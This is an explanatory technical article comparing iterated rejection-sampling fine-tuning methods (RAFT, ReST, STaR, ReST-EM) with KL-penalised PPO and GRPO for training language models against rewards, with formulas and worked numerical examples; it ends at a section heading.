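# Iterated rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RAFT, ReST, expert iteration) compared with KL-penalised PPO

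## How does KL-penalised PPO train a language model against a reward?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. Post-training then changes how the model behaves, so that it follows instructions, declines harmful requests or works through mathematics problems correctly. Much of post-training uses rewards. The model writes answers, some procedure gives each answer a numerical score (the reward), and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

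Two families of algorithms do that last step. A rejection-sampling loop samples many answers to each prompt, keeps only the best, fine-tunes the model on them and repeats; RAFT, ReST and expert iteration are versions of it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead adjusts the model a little after every batch of answers, making tokens that did better than expected more likely and those that did worse less likely. The form of PPO that became usual for chat models also has a KL penalty for moving away from the model that training began with. PPO is much more complicated than rejection sampling, and most of the terms used to discuss either method come from PPO.

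### Policies, rollouts and two kinds of reward

Reinforcement learning calls the thing it trains a policy: a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. A language model already fits the description. For a prompt $x$, it gives an answer $y$ the product of its token probabilities,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and one complete answer sampled from it during training is a rollout.

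Training against a reward usually starts from a fine-tuned model rather than the raw pretrained one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set out a sequence that many later projects copied. The team first collected example answers for about 13,000 prompts and trained the model to make those answers more likely, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A frozen copy of the SFT model then serves as the reference model, and the KL penalty measures how far the model being trained has drifted from it.

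Next the team built a reward model. Hired labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a second network learned to output a single score $r(x,y)$ by minimising, over every pair with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A score gap of 2 therefore means the reward model predicts that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. These predictions are imprecise. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models trained on some groups of labelers predicted the choices of a held-out group about 70% of the time. A policy optimised heavily against a reward model can find answers that score well but are no better, or are worse, which is usually called over-optimisation.

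For mathematics and code, the reward can instead come from a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is right. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source reasoning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives +1 if the model's final answer matches the known solution and −1 otherwise. The team preferred this rule because policies often exploit the errors of reward models. To keep the check simple, they used a language model to rewrite the problems so that every answer was an integer. For example, a question whose solution was $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$ was changed to ask for $a+b+c$. The verifier still checks only the final answer, so a lucky answer after bad reasoning also receives +1.

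### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For the policy and the reference model it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, that the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and that training has moved the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 - 0.161$, or 0.37 nats. Two identical distributions give zero.

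The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them in this example gives 0.51 nats. In the order written above, the average is over answers that the policy produces, so the policy incurs a fairly small penalty for dropping an answer to which the reference model gave high probability, but a very large one for producing an answer to which the reference model gave almost none. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that the divergence becomes infinite once the policy puts any probability where the reference model has none.

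Computing the KL exactly would mean summing over all possible texts, which is infeasible, so the trainer estimates it from rollouts. For each rollout, it subtracts the reference model's log-probability of each token from the policy's and adds up the differences. The average of these summed log-ratios over many rollouts approaches the KL. Small differences per token add up quickly. If each token of a 100-token answer is 5% more likely under the policy than under the reference model, the summed log-ratio is about 4.9 nats, and the whole answer is about 130 times as likely under the policy.

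### The penalised objective

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 with the objective that later work on human feedback took over:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of a nat. Since the KL is itself an average over rollouts, the trainer can charge each rollout separately and maximise the expected value of

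$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Take a rollout with a reward of 2.0 and a summed log-ratio of 5. With $\beta = 0.1$ the charge is 0.5, which leaves 1.5. A plainer answer with a reward of 1.7 and a log-ratio of 1 keeps 1.6 and comes out ahead. (The policy that maximises the objective exactly is a reweighted copy of the reference model.)

The log-ratio depends on the weights that training changes, so differentiating $R$ produces an additional term. Wang and colleagues show that this term vanishes because it equals $-\beta$ times the gradient of the sum of all the policy's probabilities, and that sum is always 1. The trainer can therefore treat the penalty as part of the reward.

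Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It rewards the policy for keeping its outputs spread out. It keeps the policy near the texts on which the reward model was trained, because the model's scores mean little elsewhere. And because their labelers judged only the style of a continuation, the penalty was the only part of the objective that encouraged the text to make sense and stay on topic. The second reason depends most on the source of the reward, and the dispute over whether reasoning models need the penalty is largely about that reason.

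### From a score to an advantage for every token

PPO treats each token as a separate action, but the reward model scores only complete answers. In the implementations that *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes, every token receives its own share of the KL penalty, and the token that ends the answer also receives the reward model's score.

A raw score makes a poor training signal. If most answers to an easy prompt score about 2, then 2.0 is no reason to make this one likelier. PPO therefore trains a second network beside the policy, the critic or value function $V$, which predicts from the prompt and the tokens so far how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is how much better things went than the critic predicted. The policy gradient then raises or lowers the log-probability of each token in proportion to its advantage:

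$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat{A}_t\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

Subtracting a prediction that does not depend on the chosen token leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes it less noisy.

PPO estimates the advantage from one-step surprises,

$$\delta_t = R_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

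where $s_t$ is the text before token $t$, $R_t$ is that token's reward after the penalty, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. (The general formula also discounts later rewards; for language models the discount factor is normally 1.) The rollout above, squeezed into four tokens with invented critic estimates, works out as follows.

| Token | Log-ratio | Reward after penalty | Critic's estimate before the token | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
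|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −0.20 | 1.2 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 3.0 | −0.30 | 1.4 | −0.10 | 0.35 |
| 4 (end) | −0.5 | 2.05 | 1.6 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The rewards sum to 1.5, as before. With $\lambda = 1$ the first token gets credit for everything that followed, so its advantage is $1.5 - 1.2 = 0.30$, where 1.2 is the critic's prediction. With $\lambda = 0$ its advantage is −0.40, because the critic's estimate happened to fall after that token. The critic's errors can therefore reverse the direction in which training moves a token's probability. A low $\lambda$ reduces noise but relies more on the critic. Ahmadian and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on a Llama-7B model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$. This result covers only reward-model scores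 during training, on one model and dataset, but it suggests that the critic contributes less for a pretrained language model than for a robot learning from scratch.

The critic learns by regression on the rewards received. Several teams initialise it with the reward model's weights, and *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), also from OpenAI, reports that this helped learning.

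### The clipped ratio

Generating rollouts is slow, so PPO uses each batch for several gradient steps; Ziegler and colleagues passed over every batch four times. After the first step the rollouts no longer come from the current policy, and the trainer corrects for this with the ratio of new to old token probability, $\rho_t = \pi(y_t \mid \cdot)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid \cdot)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the batch. Left alone, the optimiser could push these ratios to extremes on the strength of one batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed maximising, for each token,

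$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big),$$

with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ as a typical value.

The minimum removes a token's gradient only where the policy has already moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours. Token 2 in the table has an advantage of 0.7. If a few steps raise its ratio to 1.3, the unclipped term is 0.91. The clip caps the ratio at 1.2, so the clipped term is 0.84, which is the minimum. Raising the token's probability further doesn't change this value, so its gradient is zero until the next batch. If the advantage were −0.7 and the ratio had still risen to 1.3, perhaps because of updates for other tokens, the unclipped and clipped terms would be −0.91 and −0.84. The minimum would then be the unclipped term, and its gradient would still push the token's probability back down.

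The original experiments tested PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, and the same method with no clipping or penalty averaged −0.39.

Whether language models need the clip is less clear. Ahmadian and colleagues found that it took effect less than 5% of the time in their runs, and that removing it made no real difference to the reward. By contrast, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that on mathematics, adding the probability ratio to RAFT without the clip gave worse results than plain RAFT. They guess that the clip rarely acts, but that when it does, it limits the few ratios that have moved far from 1. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*,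 removed both the ratio and the clip without hurting performance on models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Part of the disagreement may come from how many steps each team takes per batch. On the first step every ratio equals 1, so the clip has no effect. It matters more as further steps move the policy away from the one that generated the rollouts.

### Two restraints that measure from different places

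The clip and the KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves, but they measure that movement from different models. The clip measures from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which the trainer replaces with the current policy after every batch, so it limits each step but not the total distance over many batches. The KL penalty limits the total distance because it measures from the reference model, which never changes.

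If each batch can raise a token's probability by a factor of at most 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can still pass 0.1 after thirteen batches. Only the KL penalty discourages this accumulated change. Conversely, a policy could stay close to the reference model on average and still change sharply on one batch, and the penalty would register that change only afterwards.

The term "KL-penalised PPO" can be confusing because Schulman and colleagues also tested a version of PPO with a KL penalty in place of the clip. That penalty limits each policy update, as the clip does. It measures divergence from the policy before the update, with the two distributions in the opposite order from the penalty described here. This version scored at most 0.74 on the robotics tasks. In work on language models, the term almost always means a clipped objective plus a penalty against the frozen reference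 model.

### Setting the price of a nat

A fixed $\beta$ does not fix the distance. Ziegler and colleagues saw runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds end at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they chose a target KL and let $\beta$ follow:

$$e = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\Big), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e).$$

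With a target of 8 nats and a measured KL of 10, the relative error is 0.25. The controller clips this to 0.2 and raises $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.102. If the KL then falls to 7, the next update lowers $\beta$ by 1.25%. No update changes $\beta$ by more than 2%, so doubling it takes about 35 updates. Someone still has to choose the target. The book-summarising team chose $\beta$ ad hoc to get a KL in a range that seemed reasonable, and used 0.02 for most runs.

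The best KL coefficient $\beta$ also depends on how reliable the reward model is. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), lowering $\beta$ caused large drops in overall performance with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, while a 70-billion-parameter one held up far better and did better at a smaller $\beta$. A $\beta$ copied from another project may therefore be a poor fit, and a comparison that runs PPO at one untuned value may reflect the choice of $\beta$ more than the method.

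### Why four models sit in memory

KL-penalised PPO uses four networks. The policy generates the rollouts and is trained on them, and the critic is trained to predict future reward. The reward model scores the answers, and the reference model supplies the probabilities for the penalty; both stay frozen. The critic, reward model and reference model may each be about as large as the policy, though OpenAI used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT policies of every size, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable. A rejection-sampling loop has no critic to train, which is one reason it has a reputation for needing less compute.

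Three of the four models are optional in principle. A verifier can replace the reward model, an average over several rollouts can replace the critic, and training without a KL penalty needs no reference model. The methods now common for reasoning drop at least one of these models, and some drop all three.

### RLOO and GRPO: the average of a group instead of a critic

If the trainer samples several answers to the same prompt, their rewards already show what to expect from it. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to training on human preferences, compares each of $k$ answers with the average of the others:

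$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

It treats a whole answer as one action, so all its tokens share one advantage. The KL penalty stays inside $R$, as in PPO.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model, compares each answer with the average of the entire group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

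Leaving the KL penalty aside, suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and one answer in four is right. RLOO gives the right answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer −0.33, while GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58. With two right out of four, RLOO gives ±0.67 and GRPO ±1. Leaving each answer out of its own baseline average, as RLOO does, hardly matters, since it only multiplies every advantage by $k/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of answers per prompt. GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters more because it enlarges the signal from prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. When all four answers are right, or all four wrong, both methods give every answer an advantage of zero, so the prompt provides no learning signal from the reward.

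GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clip but applies the KL penalty in a different place. PPO includes the penalty in the token rewards, so it affects the policy through the critic and the advantage. GRPO computes the advantage from the reward without the penalty and subtracts $\beta$ times an estimate of the KL directly in the loss, outside the clip. The penalty can therefore be removed without changing the rest of the algorithm.

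### Runs without the penalty

*DAPO* removes the KL penalty. It argues briefly that training on human preferences aims to change behaviour without moving far from the initial model, whereas learning long chains of reasoning requires moving a long way from it, so the restriction serves no purpose. The paper offers little evidence for this. Its table of improvements shows the score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rising from 30% to 50% with five other changes, including an increase in the upper clip limit from 0.2 to 0.28, but no row isolates the KL term. Ziegler and colleagues' second reason for the penalty suggests a stronger case for removing it when a verifier supplies the reward. A reward model's scores lose their meaning far from the texts it was trained on, while a verifier's check of a final number remains valid. Their third reason still applies, however, because a verifier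 doesn't reward readable prose. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that without the penalty, the policy may drift into incoherent or irrelevant output.

Many teams have still followed *DAPO* in dropping the KL term. *UloRL* (2025), on training with very long outputs, adopts this change. The updated survey by Wang and colleagues lists OLMo 3, Magistral and Absolute Zero among the systems that train without a KL term, and *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) takes the *DAPO* objective as its baseline. But Carrino and colleagues kept the penalty in 2026, both in GRPO and in the simplified method they propose.

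This makes the name "PPO" ambiguous in published comparisons. In 2023 it normally meant a policy trained with a critic, a reward model based on human preferences, and a KL penalty that kept the policy close to its SFT model. In 2025, Xiong and colleagues compared RAFT with PPO and GRPO using a verifier. They state the objective as expected reward alone, and the losses they write out have no KL term. A rejection-sampling loop that matches "PPO" in this newer setting may therefore have matched an algorithm without a KL penalty, and it would take further evidence to show that it also matches KL-penalised PPO.

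## How do RAFT, ReST and expert iteration work?

In a rejection-sampling loop the training step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the reward only decides which answers go into the training set. The versions differ in their details, but all of them fit one template:

```
policy ← starting model
repeat, one round at a time:
    take a set of prompts
    for each prompt:
        sample K answers from the policy
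        score each answer with a reward model or verifier
    kept ← the answers that pass the filter
    (optional) add older data to kept
    fine-tune on kept, beginning from the current policy
        or from the starting model
    policy ← the fine-tuned model
stop when the reward on held-out prompts no longer rises
```

The fine-tuning step maximises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{kept}} \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

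so every kept answer counts equally, and a rejected answer doesn't appear in the sum at all. Rejected answers usually become less likely anyway, because the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1.

This is closer to a policy gradient than it looks. As Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, pointed out, if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the gradient of the expected reward is

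$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(y \text{ is right})\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first gradient step of each round uses answers the current policy has just sampled, so fine-tuning on the correct ones follows the policy gradient without a baseline, up to a scale factor. From the second step on, the answers come from a slightly outdated policy. The basic loop lacks the probability ratio that PPO uses to correct for this.

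### From tree search to repeated sampling

The loop comes from game-playing programs. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration, which trains a fast neural network, the apprentice, to imitate a slower tree search, the expert. The apprentice picks a move immediately, while the expert looks ahead through many possible continuations, using the apprentice's suggestions to decide which to explore. The apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert searches for good moves in them, and the apprentice trains on the expert's choices. A better apprentice guides the search better, so the expert improves too. The batch version retrains the network from scratch each round, while the online version pools the data from earlier rounds.

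Most language-model versions replace the tree search with a much cruder method. They sample several complete answers and use the reward to choose among them, so the "expert" is the policy plus a filter. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes its method as a model learning from its own best-of-K answers. The initial model, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA after SFT, had an average reward of 0.77. Taking the best of eight samples from that model raised the average to 2.91. After training, the policy reached 2.18 with a single answer, about two-thirds of the way from the original apprentice to the original expert.

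Sampling more answers strengthens the expert only slowly. If rewards lie in a range of width $B$, the expected best of $K$ samples exceeds the average by at most $B\sqrt{\ln K / 2}$. Going from 8 samples to 32 takes four times as much sampling and raises this ceiling by 29%. In practice, the final reward rose from 2.18 with $K=8$ to 2.33 with $K=32$. Dong and colleagues give this slow improvement as their reason for repeating the loop rather than drawing a very large number of samples once.

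The names in this literature overlap. Many authors now use "expert iteration" for any loop of this kind, with or without a search. Xiong and colleagues cite the 2017 work as a source for RAFT and treat "rejection sampling" as another name for RAFT. It is therefore safer to check an experiment's settings than to infer its method from the name.

### RAFT keeps the best answer to each prompt

RAFT stands for reward-ranked fine-tuning. In each round, Dong and colleagues took 2,048 prompts from a pool of about 82,000 and sampled 8, 16 or 32 answers to each, depending on the run. A reward model scored the answers, and the team fine-tuned the current policy on only the best answer to each prompt for two epochs (two passes over the data). They then moved on to another batch of prompts. Runs with 16 or 32 samples levelled off after 10 to 12 rounds, and runs with 8 samples took 15 to 18.

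RAFT only compares answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt, or doubling them all, doesn't change which answer it selects. This suits reward models, because their pairwise training doesn't determine the overall level of the scores. PPO is more sensitive to the scale of the reward, because doubling all the scores halves the relative weight of the KL penalty. The drawback of ranking is that every prompt adds an answer to the fine-tuning data, even when all K answers are bad.

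The main RAFT runs had no KL penalty, but the method allows one. With the penalty, the trainer ranks the K answers by the penalised reward $R(x,y)$ instead of the raw score. The penalty acts less directly than in PPO because it can only change which of the K answers is selected. If the same answer ranks highest with or without the penalty, the training step is identical.

### ReST reuses one large sample with rising thresholds

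Generating text is slow, so Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, tried to get more training out of each batch of samples by splitting the loop into two kinds of step. A Grow step samples a large dataset from the policy. Several Improve steps then fine-tune on that dataset, each with a stricter filter than the last, before the next Grow step.

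ReST was tested on machine translation, using a learned scoring model with its output rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The Grow step sampled 100 translations of each source sentence in IWSLT 2014, a German–English dataset, which produced about 16 million pairs. It sampled 25 translations per sentence for a much larger Chinese–English dataset and 1,000 for a small internal dataset.

On the German–English data, the first Improve step kept the pairs that scored above 0.7. Later steps raised the threshold to 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. The other datasets had fewer Improve steps and skipped the lowest thresholds. The first threshold has to be above the policy's current average reward, so that the kept answers are better than what the policy typically writes. Each Improve step continues from the policy that the previous step produced. It uses a lower learning rate because a higher threshold leaves less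 data, and language models quickly overfit small datasets. The original human translations that pass the same threshold stay in the training data to keep the policy from straying.

Filtering produced most of the gain. On German–English, the supervised model averaged 70.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. Fine-tuning on the whole unfiltered grown dataset raised the average to 71.9, while four Improve steps on the same dataset raised it to 77.8. A second Grow step followed by three Improve steps raised it to 83.1. However, the same reward model did both the filtering and the scoring, and human raters ranked the ReST variants in a different order. The policies were also networks built for translation rather than general chat models.

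A single threshold for all prompts can leave a hard sentence with no training data. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore also tried a separate cut-off for each sentence, at a fixed percentile of its own scores, and got similar results. This makes ReST similar to RAFT, which they describe as a special case of ReST with one Improve step per Grow step and a cut-off at a fixed quantile.

### STaR and ReST-EM keep the correct answers

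When a verifier supplies the reward, the natural filter is to keep the correct responses. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) did this with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Zelikman and colleagues put about ten worked examples in the prompt and had the model write out its reasoning and a final answer for each training problem. They generated one response per problem by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and kept the responses whose final answer was correct.

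STaR samples each round's answers from the newest model, but then fine-tunes the original GPT-J on the kept answers to avoid overfitting. Each round therefore has to relearn everything from its own dataset. That would be hard with RAFT's batches of 2,048 prompts, whereas STaR usually goes through the whole training set every round. Fine-tuning also gets longer, with 40 gradient steps in the first round and 20% more in each round than in the one before. On grade-school mathematics, the team capped it at 7,912 steps, the length reached in the thirtieth round.

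With a correctness filter, the model learns nothing from problems it fails, so the loop stalls once the model stops solving new ones. STaR addresses this with "rationalisation", in which the model sees the correct answer to each failed problem as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. If the reasoning reaches that answer, it joins the training set with the hint removed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rationalisation raised the share of training questions in use from 70% to 87%, and accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it supplied reasoning for only 0.5% of the training problems, and accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

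Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, simplified ReST for problems with a right-or-wrong reward. They named their version ReST-EM after expectation–maximisation, the statistical procedure from which they derived the loop. They used Google's PaLM 2 models, which were much stronger than GPT-J, and sampled at random instead of greedily. In each round, they drew 32 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. For APPS, a set of programming exercises, they drew 64 solutions to each of 2,342 problems and counted a program as correct if it passed the tests. Like STaR, ReST-EM restarts from the base model every round. It adds no human-written solutions to the training set. It also doesn't need rising thresholds, because when the reward is either 0 or 1, any threshold between them keeps the same answers.

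ReST-EM keeps at most 10 correct solutions per problem, because easy problems would otherwise dominate the training set. Suppose the model solves one problem in 29 of its 32 attempts and another in 2. Without the cap, the easy problem would get more than fourteen times the weight of the hard one. The cap reduces this to five times.

The two teams disagree about how to get more training data from hard problems. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the output more random, as an alternative to rationalisation. The resulting models were consistently worse than models trained with neither technique, because more of the right answers came from bad reasoning. Singh and colleagues found the same fault in rationalisation, which produced many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning in their preliminary experiments. Both techniques have this problem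 because the filter checks only the final answer. Random sampling may have worked for Singh's team but not Zelikman's because Singh's starting model was stronger. GPT-J solved only 3% of GSM8K before training, so luck probably accounted for a larger share of its correct answers.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether sampling again from the improved policy helps. On MATH, a single round with three times as many solutions per problem gave 40.3% accuracy, compared with 41% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. New samples from the improved policy seem to help slightly more than extra samples from the old one, but the differences are small and noise could account for some of them. On APPS, the second round made test results worse.

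### One round by hand

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?", whose correct answer is 408, and the policy generates eight answers. The scores below are invented and use ReST's scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Final number | Reward-model score | Best of 8 | Threshold of 0.8 | Correctness filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 408 | 0.92 | | kept | kept |
| 2 | 408 | 0.85 | | kept | kept |
| 3 (same text as 2) | 408 | 0.85 | | kept | kept |
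| 4 | 408 | 0.74 | | | kept |
| 5 (no working shown) | 408 | 0.55 | | | kept |
| 6 (clear working with one slip) | 398 | 0.96 | kept | kept | |
| 7 | 418 | 0.81 | | kept | |
| 8 | 368 | 0.40 | | | |

RAFT keeps only answer 6, which is wrong but well presented, because the reward model gives it the highest score. If the reward model makes the same mistake on many prompts, RAFT will train the policy to write tidy but wrong arithmetic.

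ReST would use this prompt several times. At a threshold of 0.7 it keeps six answers, at 0.8 five, at 0.9 only answers 1 and 6, and at 0.95 only answer 6. At 0.99 it keeps none, so the prompt drops out. Raising the threshold removes bad answers as long as the scores track quality, but here the highest-scoring answer is wrong.

ReST-EM keeps all five correct answers, since they don't reach the cap of 10. Answer 5 shows no reasoning but counts as much as answer 1, and the text shared by answers 2 and 3 counts twice. STaR would generate one greedy answer instead of eight samples. If that answer were 398, STaR would try again with the correct answer, 408, as a hint.

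A KL penalty could change which answer RAFT selects, but not in the first round, because the policy and the reference model are then identical and every log-ratio is zero. Suppose that in a later round the log-ratio is 6 for answer 6 and 1 for answer 1, and that $\beta$ is 0.01. The penalty lowers the reward to 0.90 for answer 6 and 0.91 for answer 1, so RAFT trains on answer 1, which is correct.

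GRPO would use all eight answers. Five are right, so with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of 0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. The correctness filter in effect replaces these advantages with 1 and 0. Both methods raise the probability of the right answers, but only GRPO directly lowers the probability of the wrong ones.

### The design choices side by side

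The settings below come from the main experiments with each method. Xiong and colleagues' 2025 version of RAFT has its own column because it shares little with the 2023 version beyond the basic idea. RAFT++ is their extension of the 2025 version.

| | STaR | RAFT (2023) | ReST | ReST-EM | RAFT and RAFT++ (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter rule | Correct final answer | Highest reward among K answers | Reward above a rising threshold | Correct final answer, or program passes the tests | Correct final answer |
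| Samples per prompt | 1, greedy | 8, 16 or 32 | 25, 100 or 1,000 | 32 or 64 | 4 |
| Prompts per round | Usually the whole training set, e.g. 9,741 | 2,048 | Whole training set, from about 3,000 to 36 million | Whole training set, 7,500 or 2,342 | 1,024 |
| Rounds | 16 to 46 | 10 to 18 | 1 or 2 Grow steps | Up to 3 | More than 100 |
| Fine-tuning begins from | Original model | Current policy | Current policy | Base model | Current policy |
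| Original data mixed in | Only as worked examples in the prompt | No | Yes, if above the threshold | Only as worked examples in the prompt | No |
| Duplicates removed | Not needed, one answer per prompt | Not needed, one answer per prompt | No | No, but at most 10 solutions per problem | No |

A round of ReST is a far larger undertaking than a round of RAFT, so results from two rounds of one method are weak evidence about two rounds of the other. The cap in ReST-EM limits how much weight each problem gets but not how similar its solutions can be, so ten nearly identical solutions would pass.

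Whether the model is restarted or continued affects how well it does outside its training tasks. Singh and colleagues compared the two on APPS and found about the same scores there, but the restarted model did much better on HumanEval, a separate programming test.

### Offline by degrees

People often call PPO "online" and rejection-sampling loops "offline". An offline method trains on a fixed dataset, while an online method keeps collecting new samples from the policy as it changes. In practice, the important factor is how far the policy moves between rounds of sampling, which varies greatly among rejection-sampling loops.

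ReST is the closest of the three to offline training because it takes many gradient steps on each set of samples. On the German–English data, each of the five Improve steps ran for 500,000 gradient steps, so the policy trained for about 2.5 million steps on one set of samples. ReST-EM draws 240,000 solutions to the MATH problems per round and trains on the correct ones, up to a cap per problem. In its 2023 experiments, RAFT sampled between 16,384 and 65,536 answers per round, kept 2,048 of them, and trained on those for two epochs.

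Xiong and colleagues' version of RAFT is close to the online end. It samples 4 answers to each of 1,024 prompts and trains in mini-batches of 512. If the 512 refers to prompts, the policy takes two gradient steps before sampling new answers. If it refers to answers, one pass takes at most eight steps, and fewer once the filter removes wrong answers. The steps are also smaller because the learning rate is 10⁻⁶, a twentieth of the rate Dong and colleagues used.

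In the 2025 comparison, RAFT and GRPO ran with the same number of prompts and answers and the same mini-batches, so they were about equally on-policy. Any difference between their results has to come from how each uses its samples, especially whether it trains on wrong answers. The comparison didn't test what happens when a model trains for a long time on old samples, as in ReST.

The basic loop can also train on answers from a different model, because its loss doesn't depend on how likely an answer was under the model that wrote it. Dong and colleagues tried this with GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model whose average reward started at −1.23. RAFT on its own answers raised the reward to 0.21, and training on answers that a LLaMA model had produced during its own RAFT run raised it to 0.74. Singh and colleagues found something similar on MATH, where a smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from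 a larger model's solutions than from its own. PPO can't use another model's answers so easily, because many of its probability ratios would be far from 1.

### RAFT++ adds PPO's ratio and clip

To correct for outdated samples within a round, Xiong and colleagues added PPO's ratio and clip to RAFT and called the result RAFT++. For each token of a kept answer, it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\big),$$

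averaged over the tokens of the answer, where $\rho_t$ is PPO's ratio of new to old token probability. This is PPO's clipped objective with an advantage of 1 for every kept answer and 0 for every rejected one.

Since the advantage is never negative, the lower limit of the clip has no effect, and the expression simplifies to $\min(\rho_t, 1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, the clip would raise a ratio of 0.7 to 0.8, but the minimum is still 0.7. At this setting, RAFT++ stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by 20% within the round.

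The ratio also changes how much weight tokens below that limit get in the update. The gradient of $\rho_t$ is $\rho_t \nabla \log \pi$, so a token whose probability has halved during the round gets half the weight it would get in plain RAFT. A token with a ratio of 1.15 gets 1.15 times the weight, and one with a ratio of 1.25, which is above the limit, gets none. Plain RAFT weights all three equally. The difference appears only after the first gradient step of a round.

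The published formula keeps every answer that ties for the highest reward on its prompt. With a right-or-wrong reward, this normally means all the correct answers. But when all four answers are wrong, they also tie, and the formula taken literally would keep them for training. Xiong and colleagues make clear that RAFT drops incorrect answers, so a prompt with no correct answer contributes nothing to training, as in GRPO.

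RAFT++ did better than plain RAFT in the mathematics experiments, which also included a version of RAFT++ with the higher upper clipping limit of 0.28 from *DAPO*. Only the upper limit has any effect in RAFT++, so raising it lets the tokens of correct answers gain more probability in each round.

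## What distribution does each method push the model toward?

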